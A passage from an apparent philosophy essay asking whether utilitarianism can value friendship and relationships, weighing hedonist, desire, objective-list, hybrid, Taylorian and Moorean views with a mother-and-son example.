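Finally, Sidgwick challenged those who think several things are good in themselves to say how much pain we may cause for the sake of knowledge, and how much knowledge we should give up for freedom. He had found no systematic answer that deserved serious consideration, except to measure all these things by happiness. Hedonists, who hold that only pleasure is good in itself, have an advantage here because they need only one scale. But the difficulty of weighing several goods is poor evidence that there is only one. Parents may not know how to weigh one child's schooling against another's health, for example, but they don't conclude from this that only schooling matters.

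### Love and friendship as means

Sidgwick argued that affection is one of the most important means to happiness. His theory therefore gives friends a reason to care about each other, and it would be hard to believe if it didn't. Affection is a great pleasure in itself, it makes people enjoy what they do for each other, and the giver feels a "sympathetic echo" of the pleasure she gives. People who love each other also take the trouble to find out what the other needs, so their help is more likely to be useful. And friends can give advice about private troubles that most of us would not accept from anyone else.

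Much of this happiness depends on people caring about something besides their own pleasure. A mother who wanted only to feel relieved would miss the pleasures that come from caring how her son is. Sidgwick concluded that it makes sense to pursue truth, freedom and other ideals for their own sakes, since people are happier when they do, with happiness as the standard for how far to pursue them. Sharon Hewitt Rawlette (2010), in *What do our intuitions about the experience machine really tell us*, argued that hedonism may even justify treating things besides pleasure as good in themselves. If so, the fact that people treat them that way is weak evidence against hedonism.

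A hedonist can explain the mother's wish for knowledge in the same way, without supposing that the knowledge is good in itself. Mothers who care about the truth notice when their sons are in trouble and try to help, so families have good reason to encourage concern for the truth. A woman raised with that concern would mind being fooled even on the rare occasion when the deception was harmless.

But we can explain an attitude by its usefulness whether or not it is correct. Parents also teach their children to avoid pain for equally practical reasons, and no hedonist concludes from this that pain is not bad. Anyone who dismisses the wish for truth as merely a useful habit has to explain why the wish for pleasure is different.

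### Rawlette's claim that we observe goodness

Rawlette answers this in her later essay, *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, by claiming that we are directly acquainted with the goodness of pleasure and the badness of pain. She imagines a scientist who lists every quality of human experience. After describing the colours, sounds and smells, the scientist comes to two qualities that can be described only as "good" and "bad". For Rawlette, being good in itself simply means having the first of these qualities, and we would not have the concept if we had never felt that quality.

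Moore objected to definitions of this kind. He thought "good" and "pleasant" can't mean the same thing, because we can sensibly ask whether pleasure is good but not whether it is pleasant. Rawlette replies that "good" often means good all things considered. A torturer's pleasure is not good in that sense, because a taste for cruelty does so much harm. But she accepts that his pleasure, taken by itself, is as good as an equal pleasure in nursing an injured bird. She would presumably say the same about the politician who gloats over his rival.

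She also cites medical evidence that some patients who take morphine, or who have had certain brain operations, still feel the sensations of pain but no longer find them bad, which suggests that the badness is a separate quality. Opiates also reduce signs of distress in animals that have lost their companions, and grief seems to share some brain pathways with the unpleasantness of physical pain. So the mother's year of worry may have had something in common with a toothache, which would let a hedonist put both on one scale. The evidence gives some support to the idea that bad experiences feel alike in one respect, but no brain study could establish that badness itself is this feeling.

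If goodness is a private feeling, it is unclear why anyone should promote it in other people. Rawlette answers that when we feel pain, its badness seems to give anyone who can help a reason to do so, without singling out a particular person who ought to act. She also doubts that people are tied to their future selves closely enough for their future pain to matter only to them. She had argued in her doctoral dissertation, *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism* (Hewitt 2008), that the value of such experiences is strictly additive. She therefore adds up the goods of separate people, as McTaggart did. But she appeals to what pleasure feels like, whereas he assumed that only conscious beings and their states are good.

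Even if we observe that pleasure is good, it may not be the only good. Children first learn what length is from things they can hold, and later apply the idea to the distance between stars. Perhaps we similarly learn what goodness is from pleasure and can then recognise it in a friendship. Rawlette would say that goodness is more like pain, because an unfelt pain makes no sense. But we can't settle which comparison is right by examining a pleasure more closely, so here her case depends on her definition.

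### What the mother's letter is worth

A hedonist values the mother's knowledge only for the gladness it gave her and for anything it later leads her to do. Sidgwick described love as a pleasurable emotion, which seems to depend on "a certain sense of union" with another person, combined with a desire for that person's company and good. The hedonist values the *sense* of union, but values the union itself only for its effects on somebody's feelings.

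The table below uses the earlier figures of 5 for the mother's relief and 7 for the son's happiness, with matching negative figures for her distress and his misery.

| What happens | Mother | Son | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No letter comes, and the son is happy | −5 | 7 | 2 |
| The son writes to her lovingly, and he is happy | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| The son never thinks of her and pays a firm to write loving letters, and he is just as happy | 5 | 7 | 12 |
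| A forger writes that the son is happy, but he is miserable | 5 | −7 | −2 |
| The son writes honestly that he is miserable | −5 | −7 | −12 |

The two totals of 12 show a difficulty for the view. If the firm keeps up the letters for the rest of the mother's life, and nobody ever feels any different because of the deception, a hedonist must rank it equal to the truth. When the son is miserable, a hedonist must even rank the forged letter above the honest one.

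Hedonists can fairly reply that in real life such a deception would almost always have other effects. A mother who believes the forgery will not send money or get on a plane, and her son may suffer longer as a result. Or she may find out. Even when a story rules out these effects, our reactions may not adjust. Rawlette made this point about Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that provides a lifetime of pleasant illusions. She also holds that the goodness of a situation depends on the feelings of the people in it, not on how others feel when they think about it, so a reader's dismay on the mother's behalf does not make her situation worse. These replies may explain why someone would wrongly rank the firm's letters below the son's, but a consistent hedonist still has to accept that the two totals are equal.

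McTaggart could avoid this consequence, because he left open whether truth makes a belief more valuable. If it does, the mother is in a better state when her son wrote to her than when the firm did, although she feels the same in both cases. McTaggart would still insist on two separate goods, one in her and one in him. But the value of hers would now depend partly on her son's state of mind, as it does on a wide account of welfare.

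## The view that relationships are good for each person in them

A utilitarian can keep adding up the welfare of separate people but switch from felt welfare to wide welfare. Let $s_m$ and $s_s$ stand for the mother's and the son's states of consciousness, and $r$ for relations between them, such as her knowing that he is happy. Then

$$\text{felt: } u_m = f(s_m), \qquad \text{wide: } u_m = g(s_m, s_s, r).$$

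The total is still $u_m + u_s$, though his happiness may now be counted twice, and everything good is still good for her or for him. But the theory now includes Wolff's interpersonal values as parts of what is good for individual people.

Defenders of this view disagree about why relationships are good for a person. *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), sets out the classification that most philosophers still use. Hedonists say that a person's life goes best when it is happiest, desire theorists say that it goes best when it fulfils her desires, and objective-list theorists say that certain things are good for her whether or not she wants them. More than a century earlier, John Stuart Mill had tried to argue from hedonism to a wider view.

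### Mill on the parts of happiness

In the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism*, Mill said that people first want money for the pleasures it buys. Because they associate it with those pleasures, some come to want it for itself, as a miser does when he would rather keep money than spend it. Mill thought money had then become part of the miser's happiness. He thought the same could happen with power, fame and virtue, although a love of virtue benefits a person's neighbours and a love of money often harms them.

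Friendship can grow in this way. Two colleagues start sharing a car to work because petrol is expensive, and after ten years each would be sorry if they stopped sharing the drive. On Mill's account, each now wants the other's company as part of his own happiness.

Mill's account explains how wants change, but the example of the miser shows that almost anything could become part of someone's happiness in this way. Mill also wrote that people who want virtue for its own sake want it because the consciousness of having it is a pleasure, or the consciousness of lacking it is a pain. If the same is true of friendship, the colleague wants the *consciousness* of having a friend, and a convincing false friend could give him that. Anyone who wants the friendship itself to count has to give up Mill's definition of happiness as pleasure. Desire theorists do this by keeping what he said about wanting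 and dropping the requirement that the object be pleasant.

### Friendship as something people want

Parfit doubted that pleasure was a single kind of feeling. He could find no quality shared by quenching a great thirst, reading a tragedy and "knowing that one's child is happy", though Rawlette later claimed that all pleasures do share one. Parfit thought the only thing pleasures had in common was that people want them while they are having them. This led him to a revised hedonism, on which one experience is better for a person than another if she prefers it. On this theory, Sigmund Freud was better off refusing painkillers near the end of his life, because he preferred thinking in torment to being confused and euphoric. But the theory counts only preferences about what a person can detect in her own consciousness, so it is still an account of felt welfare.

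The simplest wide theory holds that fulfilling any of a person's desires benefits that person. In Parfit's famous counterexample, I meet a stranger who has what people believe to be a fatal disease, and I strongly want him to recover. We never meet again, and he recovers without my ever hearing of it. The theory implies that his recovery makes my life go better, which Parfit found implausible. Readers usually picture the stranger on a train because Parfit had introduced him on one earlier in his book, as Heathwood (2020) points out in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*.

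Parfit's remedy, which he called the Success Theory, was to count only desires about one's own life. He tested it on a parent in exile who can never hear from her children. On this theory, if an avalanche kills one of them, that is not bad for her, however much she wanted the child to live. But suppose she worked hard to bring them up well and their lives fail partly because of her mistakes. That is bad for her even though she never learns of it, because her desire to be a successful parent is about her own life. Parfit thought this would be true even if their lives went wrong only after she died.

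Under this restriction, the mother in the earlier example gained nothing from her son's happiness during the year of silence, because "my son is happy" is about his life. Her wish to *know* that he is happy is at least partly about her own life. Heathwood describes a stricter rule by the philosopher Mark Overvold, which gives a similar result. It counts a person's desire only if the desired state of affairs cannot exist at a time when that person does not. This rule excludes the mother's wish for $q$, because her son can be happy when she does not exist, but it keeps her wish for $K_m q$, because she must exist to know that he is happy. The restrictions that desire theorists introduced to deal with the stranger therefore tend to exclude wishes about another person's separate state and to keep wishes for a relation with that person.

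Theories that count only desires about a person's own life, such as the Success Theory, probably exclude too much. Heathwood gives the example of a sports fan who wants her team to win as strongly as she wants most things in her own life. Her team's win seems good for her, but the Success Theory implies that it isn't. The same problem arises for a mother's desire that her son be happy, which she may want more than anything for herself. The theory still excludes her desire if she rewords it as a desire to live the life of someone whose son is happy. Parfit compared this move to saying that Confucius changed when Parfit cut himself shaving, because it became true of Confucius that he had lived on a planet where this would happen. Heathwood concludes that the problem of remote desires still has no generally accepted solution.

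Desire theorists also have to decide how to count the desires they include. Parfit imagined a drug that makes a person wake every morning with a powerful craving for another dose. The craving gives her neither pleasure nor pain, and she can always satisfy it at once. If we add up her fulfilled desires, the drug greatly improves her life. Parfit thought it more plausible to count only what people want for their lives as a whole. On that approach, a wish to have close friends would count, but a compulsion to check one's phone for messages would not.

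Heathwood's case of the Brand-New Life is still a problem for desire theories of welfare. A billionaire offers to move you to a city you dislike, with a career that bores you and friends you don't want to meet. You will never see your present friends or family again. A pill will gradually make you want all of it, so you will have far more of what you want than if you stay. Heathwood suspects that few people who are attached to their friends would even consider the offer. A desire theorist can reply that they refuse out of loyalty, and that loyalty often goes against self-interest. But if the present friendships are good for a person *because* she wants them, it is hard to explain why equally wanted replacements wouldn't be just as good for her.

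### Friendship as a good in itself

Objective-list theories count friendship among the things that benefit people whether or not they want them. Parfit suggested that the things good for people might include knowledge, moral goodness and being a good parent, and that the things bad for them might include betrayal, manipulation and sadistic pleasure. In *The Elements of Well-Being*, Hooker notes that someone can be satisfied with his life while being mistaken about whether he has good friends.

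Parfit observed that desire theories and list theories can agree about every actual case and still give opposite explanations. A desire theorist says that deception is bad for people because they don't want it, whereas a list theorist says that they don't want it because it is bad for them. List theorists can also exclude hostile relationships. A politician who wants his beaten rival to see him gloating has a strong desire about his own life, so fulfilling it would benefit him on a simple desire theory. A list theorist can deny this, because a list that includes friendship need not include gloating. On a list theory, a lonely man who has stopped wanting friends may also still be missing something good.

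The drawback is that a list may credit people with benefits they have no use for. Suppose the lonely man has friends who visit him every week, and he would be just as content if they stopped coming. Heathwood reports that many fair-minded people cannot accept that a life could greatly benefit someone whom it leaves completely cold. Hurka (2019), in *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good*, cites an example from Alexander Sarch that gives some support to the opposite view. A person who can feel neither pleasure nor pain but still achieves remarkable things seems to have a better life than someone who joylessly watches paint dry. Friendship is a harder case than achievement, though, because caring about a friend seems to be part of having one.

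### Theories that require both

Parfit ended his appendix with a proposal that combines the rival views. He suggested that what is good for a person may be to know things, to be active, and to love and be loved, while strongly wanting just these things. Either half alone might have little or no value. He thought that hedonists who argue, as Sidgwick did, from the claim that knowledge is worthless without enjoyment assume that a whole is worth only the sum of its parts.

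Hurka distinguishes a radical version, where each half has no value alone, from a moderate one, where each has some value and the combination has more. In a radical version, the mother's gladness and her knowledge might be worth 0 each when separate and 8 together. In a moderate version, they might be worth 3 and 2 when separate, and still 8 together. The table compares the theories on four variants of her story.

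| What happens | Felt welfare | All desires count | Only desires about her own life count | Objective list including knowledge | Radical hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her son writes, and she is glad to know that he is happy | She benefits | She benefits | She benefits | She benefits | She benefits |
| He is happy, but she never hears | No benefit | She benefits | No benefit | No benefit | No benefit |
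| She learns that he is happy but no longer cares | No benefit | No benefit | No benefit | She benefits | No benefit |
| He is happy, but her gladness comes from a stranger's letter | She benefits fully | She benefits in part | She benefits in part | Only if pleasure is also on the list | No benefit |

Hurka argues that hybrid theories are less of a compromise than they look. If someone reads poetry without enjoying it while eating chocolate she enjoys, she has a worthwhile activity and a pleasure, but they don't form a valuable whole. The pleasure must be in the poetry, and in what makes it good. Similarly, a salesman who enjoys a client's company only because of the commission does not have a friend in the relevant sense. The pleasure has to suit its object, and the person who feels it doesn't decide whether it does. Hurka concludes that hybrid theories mostly combine one objective good,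 such as poetry or friendship, with another, the right attitude to it.

Hurka then asks whether the combination adds anything. In one of his examples, which is very close to the mother's case, you take pleasure in what you believe is another person's happiness. Her happiness is good, and so is your pleasure, both as a pleasure and as a kind attitude. Hurka doubts that there is any further value if your belief is true. On his view, using the earlier figures, the total for mother and son would be 12 whether the letter came from the son or from the stranger. He admits that others may not share this intuition.

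Someone who agrees with him could still prefer the true letter if they count knowledge as a separate good. But as knowledge, knowing how her son is getting on seems worth no more than knowing how somebody else's son is. The mother cares about it because he is *her* son. To account for that, the theory must include the relationship itself on its list of goods, so hybrid theorists would have to defend the value of a loving relationship separately from that of true belief.

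### Kagan's objection

Each of these theories allows a fact outside a person to be part of what is good for her. Shelly Kagan, an American moral philosopher, found this puzzling. In *The limits of well-being* (1992), he argued that anything of ultimate benefit to a person has to make a difference in *her*, because otherwise there would be nothing in it for her. On his view, a person is a body and a mind, so a fact that alters neither does not benefit her. The journal printed an *Erratum* because it had misstated his view as the claim that a person is only "a collection of mental states", which would mean that even the state of her body could not be part of her welfare.

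Suppose two mothers are exactly alike in body and mind, but one has a letter from her son and the other has the stranger's letter. By Kagan's argument, they are equally well off. The argument also applies to friendship, since being someone's friend depends partly on the other person. It also explains why Parfit did not benefit when the stranger in his example recovered.

Kagan (1994), in *Me and My Life*, offered a way to keep some of the opposing intuition. He argued that philosophers had confused being well off with having a life that goes well, and that different standards may apply to each. Parfit had opened his appendix by treating what is best for someone and what makes her life go best as the same question. If Kagan is right, the first mother may have a better life than the second without being better off, because her dealings with other people are part of her life but not part of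 her.

One reply is that Kagan's premises establish what a person consists of, but not which facts can be good or bad for her. When a sailor drowns, his wife becomes a widow at once, although nothing in her changes until the news arrives. Many people would say that something terrible has already happened to her. Kagan can answer that her *life* gets worse when he drowns, but *she* is harmed only when the news arrives. Both descriptions fit the facts, so the example doesn't settle the dispute.

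Hybrid theorists can accept part of Kagan's argument. The stranger's recovery changes nothing in the person who wished for it, but a mother who is glad to learn that her son is happy has changed. She plainly benefits, even if part of what makes this good lies outside her. Hurka notes that Kagan later explored a theory on which well-being consists in enjoying good things, and was attracted to the idea that these could include other people's knowledge. Hurka sees a tension between that idea and the earlier argument. The example of the two mothers shows why, since both are glad and they are alike inside, but only one is enjoying something real.

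A utilitarian could also accept Kagan's distinction and add up how well people's *lives* go, so that friendship would still count toward the total. But much of utilitarianism's appeal comes from the idea that we should help people for their own sakes, and it is harder to see why we should improve someone's life in a way that does her no good. A utilitarian who prefers to add up how well off people are must value friendship much as Bentham did, for its effects on each friend.

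### Separate people and social people

Even if the wide account of welfare succeeds, critics may still object to how utilitarians think about persons. Wolff thought utilitarianism separates people too much. John Rawls made the opposite complaint, that it does not "take seriously the distinction between persons", since it trades one person's loss against another's gain as if both belonged to a single life.

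Richard Yetter Chappell answered the second complaint in *Value Receptacles*. He considered a utilitarian, Connie, who has enough antivenom to save only one of two poisoned people. Saving either would produce the same total welfare, so she feels no more torn than she would between a twenty-dollar note and two tens. Chappell agreed that Connie is making a deep moral mistake, because she values only total welfare and treats the two people as interchangeable ways of increasing it.

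He proposed that utilitarians should instead value each person's welfare as a separate end, a view he called token-pluralistic utilitarianism. Connie would then have two separate desires, one for the first victim to live and one for the second to live. She would still save whoever stood to gain more. If the gains were equal, she would be torn, and whichever person she saved, she would regret the other's death for that person's sake. Chappell and Meissner (2023), in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, compare her to an art lover who smothers a fire with one painting to save five others, and who mourns the lost painting even though he thinks the sacrifice was worth making.

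Chappell also held that pleasure is good because it is good for the person who feels it, and he rejected the idea that people matter only as places where pleasure can occur. If a utilitarian of this kind somehow became convinced that a certain pain was good for Bob in itself, she would no longer see a reason to relieve it, whereas someone who simply wanted less pain in the world still would. Chappell called this concern for people's interests "welfarism", but Sen and Williams used the word in a different sense.

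Chappell's theory has more difficulty with people Connie has never heard of, since she cannot have a separate desire for the welfare of each. He suggests that a general concern for them can stand in for the particular desires she would form if she knew them. He admits that this works less well for people who may never exist, because there is nobody in particular to care about, but he thinks every moral theory has this problem.

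Token pluralism changes what a utilitarian should feel and regret, but not how outcomes are ranked. It also does little to answer Wolff. The separate ends that Chappell lists are my happiness, your happiness, Bob's and Sally's. If Bob and Sally are friends, their friendship is not another item on the list. If they quarrel and drift apart, and each makes up the loss in other ways, Chappell's utilitarian can regret what Bob lost for Bob's sake and what Sally lost for Sally's, but has no reason to regret the end of the friendship apart from those losses.

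Nikhil Venkatesh's doctoral thesis at University College London, *Utilitarianism and the Social Nature of Persons*, comes closer to Wolff's concerns by defending utilitarianism with ideas from the socialist tradition. Venkatesh is mainly answering Bernard Williams, Sen's co-author, who argued that utilitarians cannot be truly committed to their own projects because they must be ready to drop any of them whenever doing something else would do more good. For example, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons may have to take a job developing them if the person who would otherwise get it would do more damage.

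Venkatesh accepts that utilitarians must treat their projects as dispensable, but argues that everybody should, because nobody's projects are wholly their own. Projects depend on other people's labour, since even a birdwatcher needs someone to make her coat and binoculars. They also depend on shared ideas. He borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's point that a person born with a miraculous knowledge of medicine could cure the sick, but could not be a *doctor* in a society with no medical profession. Even a couple in an open marriage depend on the convention they are defying. Finally, much of what people do, such as writing music for somebody to hear, has meaning because it is for others.

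Venkatesh uses this dependence to argue for dispensability without assuming utilitarianism. One of his premises is that if I use other people's work to pursue a project, I should sometimes be prepared to give up the project for their sake, or else I am treating them as mere tools. Since every project uses other people's work, I should be prepared to give up any of them. This conclusion is weaker than utilitarianism because it leaves open when I should give up a project. It is also uncomfortable, because these projects include marriages and friendships. Venkatesh mentions someone who risks his marriage by spending his time raising money for charity.

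Venkatesh's argument is a good answer to the objection that utilitarians must picture people as self-sufficient atoms. A utilitarian can agree that almost everything a doctor values in her work depends on patients, colleagues and a recognised profession. But this is a claim about what makes her projects possible, and Venkatesh still defines overall well-being as the sum of each person's, equally weighted. He also says he is sceptical that anything beyond "cause, effect and experience" matters morally, which fits felt welfare better than wide welfare. If he holds to that, the doctor's work is thoroughly social, but its value still lies in the experiences of everyone it affects, including her and her patients.

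## The view that some goods belong to people together

Venkatesh used the social background of a doctor's work to defend utilitarianism. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor drew the opposite conclusion from the same sort of social background. In "Irreducibly Social Goods" (1990), he argued that when something has value only within a shared culture, the culture is also good, and its goodness is not a collection of benefits to separate people.

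Taylor was attacking welfarism in Sen's sense, which is unrelated to welfare payments. Rothfork's teaching notes, *Charles Taylor, Philosophical Arguments (1995)*, list three assumptions that Taylor found behind the utilitarian position. The first is consequentialism. The second is atomism, the view that only individuals are real and that they have values much as objects have qualities. The third is that every value must therefore belong to some individual, just as money always has an owner.

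Taylor's argument does not depend on rejecting consequentialism. He wrote that anyone who wants to maximise the goods a culture makes possible must want to preserve and strengthen that culture, and a consequentialist could follow that advice. He objected to the other two assumptions. Keba (2010), in *Charles Taylor and the Possibility of Individualism about Identity*, treats one as a claim about how to study people and the other as a claim about how to study goods, and stresses that Taylor was not a collectivist. Like Wolff, Taylor did not think that groups are persons.

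### Dams and armies

Some goods benefit many people at once without being social in Taylor's sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives national defence as the standard example. Sally's protection does not reduce Bob's, and she could not prevent him from being protected. Taylor accepted that such goods are public, but thought they still break down into benefits to individuals. His test was whether a thing's being good amounts to its being good "for A, for B, for C, and so on, severally".

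Suppose a dam prevents a flood that would reduce the welfare of each of 200 households by 3 units. The dam's whole value is the sum of these benefits, 600 units. Keba points out that citizens may feel intense pride in their country's defence and may sacrifice more for it than they can expect to get back, but he agrees with Taylor that defence, too, is good only because it benefits individuals.

Taylor thought that even the sharing was an accident of technology and cost. With different inventions or much more money, I might surround my property with a force field that keeps out water. That would give me all the protection the dam was meant to provide without protecting anyone else.

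### Why Taylor thought a culture is different

Taylor distinguished plain events from meaning events, which can happen only against a background of shared understanding. In *La notion taylorienne de bien irréductiblement social*, a master's thesis on the essay, Vuille (2013) gives the example of a man waving his hand. He can do that alone on a desert island, but the movement is a greeting only if he is facing someone he knows, in a society whose customs make waving a greeting.

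Taylor thought that many things people value depend on a background in this way. His examples were authentic self-expression, certain experiences of art, and dealing with others frankly and as equals. In a strictly hierarchical society, such as medieval Japan, people might have found such frankness incomprehensible or wrong. Keba reports that Taylor's favourite comparison was with language. A language survives only because people speak it, but it is not the sum of what they have said, since each of them needed it before they could say anything.

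A dam is valuable only for its effects, which we could in principle get in some other way. Taylor argued that a culture is different, because we cannot even describe frankness between equals as something separate from the culture that we could get in another way. He concluded that if this frankness is good, the culture in which it is possible is good in itself. Since a culture belongs to a whole society, it could not be supplied to one person alone.

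Vuille objects that physical matter is also indispensable to everything he enjoys. Without it there would be no coffee, films or music, yet nobody thinks that matter is good in itself. Taylor has a partial answer, which is that someone who enjoys coffee doesn't enjoy it *as* a quantity of matter, whereas a servant's daughter who is pleased that a duchess speaks to her as an equal is pleased by the meaning their culture gives the duchess's words. The culture is part of what she values, not only a precondition for it. But it doesn't follow that the culture is valuable apart from such moments. We might admire a brilliant chess move, which the rules help to make brilliant, without thinking that the rules would be worth anything if nobody played.

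The argument can also be used just as easily to show that a culture is bad. The code of duelling made a certain kind of courage possible, but it also made it possible to die over an insult. Taylor allowed for this by saying that a culture is good, other things being equal, if it makes good things possible. We then have to judge cultures by the lives people lead in them, as an individualist would have done from the start.

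Vuille also questions the claim that nobody can be deprived of a culture's benefits. Rulers can deny people schooling or political freedom, and a despot might arrange a whole society's institutions to benefit his family. This objection only partly succeeds. A despot who enjoys having people bow to him needs courtiers who know what a bow means, so he could not have this pleasure alone behind a force field. But the court is good only for him. Taylor was right that some goods, including the despot's pleasure, need a shared background, but something that many people have to take part in may benefit only one of them.

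The argument about culture also doesn't help much with the mother and her letter. Vuille observes that some acts can't exist without a custom, while others need one only for people to describe them. Nobody can greet a neighbour without a code for greeting, but a man who walks up to feed a lion is brave even if his language has no word for courage. A mother in almost any society could be glad to know that her son was happy. Taylor's remarks about friendship apply better to what the mother and her son share on the telephone.

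### Friendship and the word "we"

Taylor described two strangers in a stifling railway compartment. Each sees the other mopping his brow, so each knows that the other is hot, knows that the other knows he is hot, and so on. Then one of them remarks on the heat and the other agrees. Neither has learned anything about the temperature, but Taylor held that the heat is now a matter for *us*, rather than for me and for you separately. He called the earlier experience convergent and the later one common. People can also create a common experience without words, as when two people use a two-handed saw or a couple dances, sharing a rhythm that neither could keep alone.

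Taylor goes further here than Wolff, for whom social values consist in people's awareness of one another's awareness. The strangers already had that awareness before either spoke. Taylor thought it "futile and wrong-headed" to define a common understanding as a combination of individual states, even one that includes what each person knows about the other.

After the remark about the heat, either man can suggest opening the window, and it would be odd for the other to act as though the subject had never come up. But a sceptic can describe this change as a new set of expectations in each man. Taylor's example shows that a common understanding may involve more than mutual knowledge, but it does not rule out that a longer list of facts about the two men would be enough.

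He then applied the distinction to value. If two people both like a film, each values the film, and their agreement is a coincidence. He thought friendship is different because friends must share an understanding that their friendship is valuable. Suppose two men play chess every Thursday, and one considers it the great friendship of his life while the other is only filling time. If the first man discovers this, he learns that he never had the friendship he thought he had, although he enjoyed every game.

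Vuille replies that "we" can mean two things here. It might mean that an experience now belongs to the pair and no longer to either person, which is absurd, since both passengers are still hot. Or it might only mean that "we" has become the natural word to use. On the second reading, saying that a friendship is good for the pair just means that it is good for each friend. Vuille concludes that friendship fails Taylor's own test for an irreducibly social good, and that nothing could pass it on the definition he draws from Taylor.

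A third reading falls between these two. When two men are sawing a log together, each does his own pulling, but we can't say what he is doing without mentioning the other, because he pulls from his side and then lets the other pull back. Similarly, a friend's enjoyment of a friendship may be entirely hers, even though what she enjoys includes her friend's part in it.

### Whether a shared good is still good only for each person

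The main reply to Taylor is that he confuses what a good requires with whom it benefits. A tennis match requires two players, but it may benefit one because she wins and the other because he needed the exercise. It does not also benefit the pair as a further party distinct from the two players.

Vuille tries to save part of Taylor's view with a different definition. He suggests that some things can be good for one person only if they are also good for others. A guest cannot enjoy a party where everyone else is bored, and an athlete gets little from a race if her rivals don't care about winning. He also counts love and friendship among these goods. But he admits that goods defined this way lack the political importance Taylor wanted, since each is plainly good for the individuals involved.

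Jeremy Waldron, a legal and political philosopher, had used parties for a similar purpose in "Can Communal Goods Be Human Rights?" (1987). He asked whether people could have rights to things like solidarity or a flourishing culture, as some campaigners then claimed. He argued that guests do not each receive a party's conviviality separately, as they do their drinks. We can explain its value to any one guest only by referring to its value to the guests together. He concluded that one person cannot sensibly claim such a good as an individual right, although a group might claim it against outsiders. Waldron's argument assumes less than Taylor's, because it does not require the culture behind the party to be good in itself.

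Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), used the term "collective goods" for general features of a society, such as being tolerant or well educated. A town's water supply is public only because the water company cannot cut off particular houses, but nobody could ration a tolerant atmosphere, and how much each person gains from it depends on her own character and interests. Raz thought that such goods could matter greatly but that nobody has a right to them, because one person's interest in living in a tolerant society is rarely enough to impose a duty on everyone else. He also held that anything good is good because of what it contributes, or could contribute, to human lives. Raz therefore accepts that there are goods nobody could enjoy alone, but rejects Taylor's main claim, that the value of some goods cannot be reduced to what they contribute to individual lives.

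Taylor's best answer is that friends do each benefit, but not separately. We can describe what a household gets from the dam by saying only that its floor is dry. But we can't describe what Ann gets from her friendship with Ben without saying that Ben values it and that they both understand this, and the same goes for what Ben gets. We can still list the benefits person by person, but every entry refers to the friendship as a whole.

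This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that the benefits of friendship are private states, but not to a utilitarian who has already adopted wide welfare. If the friendship is worth 6 to Ann and 6 to Ben, the utilitarian counts a total of 12, whether or not each 6 depends on the other person. To refute the utilitarian, Taylor needs a case where two outcomes are equally good for every individual but one is still better than the other.

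The survival of a language may be the most promising case. Suppose that over three generations the people of a valley give up their language for the national one. The grandparents do not mind, the grandchildren argue and tell jokes just as well in the new language, and everybody is exactly as well off as they would otherwise have been. A welfarist must say that the change made things no worse. Taylor could say that the valley has lost songs and turns of phrase that were good in their own way, even if it has gained others just as good. But Chappell's art lover felt something similar about the painting he sacrificed and never doubted that saving the others was the better outcome. To show that the welfarist has ranked the outcomes wrongly, Taylor would have to persuade her that the new goods don't make up for the old.

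In "The Politics of Recognition" (1992), Taylor defended Quebec's aim of ensuring that future generations would keep speaking French, which goes beyond making French available to anyone who wants it. Quebec's laws prevented many French-speaking and immigrant parents from sending their children to English-language schools. Taylor thought such a policy could be legitimate if it respected fundamental rights. If the survival of French is a good over and above its benefits to individuals, the government can weigh it against those parents' wishes. Otherwise, it must show that particular people, living or future, gain enough to justify the restriction. Keba thinks Taylor's view leaves no room for partly accommodating a minority's identity and implies full autonomy for the community that sustains it.

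### Moore's organic wholes

A relationship could also add value without a culture or a couple having a good of its own. This is possible if, as Moore held, a whole can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts, a view McTaggart accepted only within one person's state. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore called such a whole an organic unity. He thought, for example, that a beautiful object has little or no value if nobody is aware of it, and that bare awareness has little value either, but that enjoying a beautiful object can be very good. He ranked affection between people and the enjoyment of beauty far above everything else we know of.

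Invented figures can illustrate this for mutual affection. Suppose Ann's affection for Ben is worth 3 by itself, and Ben's affection for Ann is also worth 3. For simplicity, the table leaves out any extra pleasure they get from learning that they are loved.

| What happens | Ann's affection | Ben's affection | Added by the whole | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann loves Ben, who is indifferent to her | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
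| They love each other, but neither ever finds out | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| They love each other and both know it | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 |

Moore distinguished the value something has *as a whole*, which is what the combination of its parts adds (the 4), from its value *on the whole*, which is the total (the 10). A combination can also reduce the total or make two evils less bad together. Moore thought deserved punishment might be a case of the latter. If a man's wickedness is worth −6 and his pain −4, their combination might add 3, for a total of −7 instead of −10. Many people will find that example repellent, but it uses the same principle.

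In Moore's theory, the parts keep their own values. Ann's affection is worth 3 in every row of the table, whether or not Ben loves her. We can therefore add the values of the parts, provided we also include a figure for the whole. Moore disagreed with Bosanquet, who thought we can't assign a value to one person's state until we know the larger experience it belongs to.

This does not require a group mind. The whole consists of two people's states and the relation between them, and nobody feels the extra 4. Moore would have rejected McTaggart's demand that all value belong to some conscious being, because Moore thought goodness never belongs to anyone. He argued that when I speak of "my own good", I can only mean that something I have is good, and that if it is good, everyone has a reason to want it to exist.

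A utilitarian who dislikes the idea of goods that belong to nobody can divide the extra 4 between the friends, counting the friendship as worth 2 more to Ann and 2 more to Ben. Adding up welfare then gives her the same total as Moore. She and Moore disagree only about whether the extra value is good *for* the friends, and the figures can't be used to decide that because the totals are the same either way.

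Moore's principle is also hard to apply. He recommended imagining a thing existing completely alone and asking how good it would be, which leaves two careful people with little to say if they get different answers. And there may be a great many wholes to consider. A theory that simply adds needs ten figures for ten people. If every group of two or more might have a value of its own, there could be

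$$2^{10} - 10 - 1 = 1013$$

further figures to settle, 45 of them for pairs. Most of these would presumably be zero, but Moore gave no rule for telling which.

### Korsgaard on how people relate

Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher in the Kantian tradition, rejects both the extra 4 and the sum it was added to. *The Reasons We Can Share* (Korsgaard 1993) begins with the question of whom a reason applies to. If everyone has a reason to promote *her own* happiness, the reason is agent-relative, and my happiness gives you no reason to do anything. If everyone has a reason to promote *anyone's* happiness, the reason is agent-neutral, and my happiness gives you a reason too.

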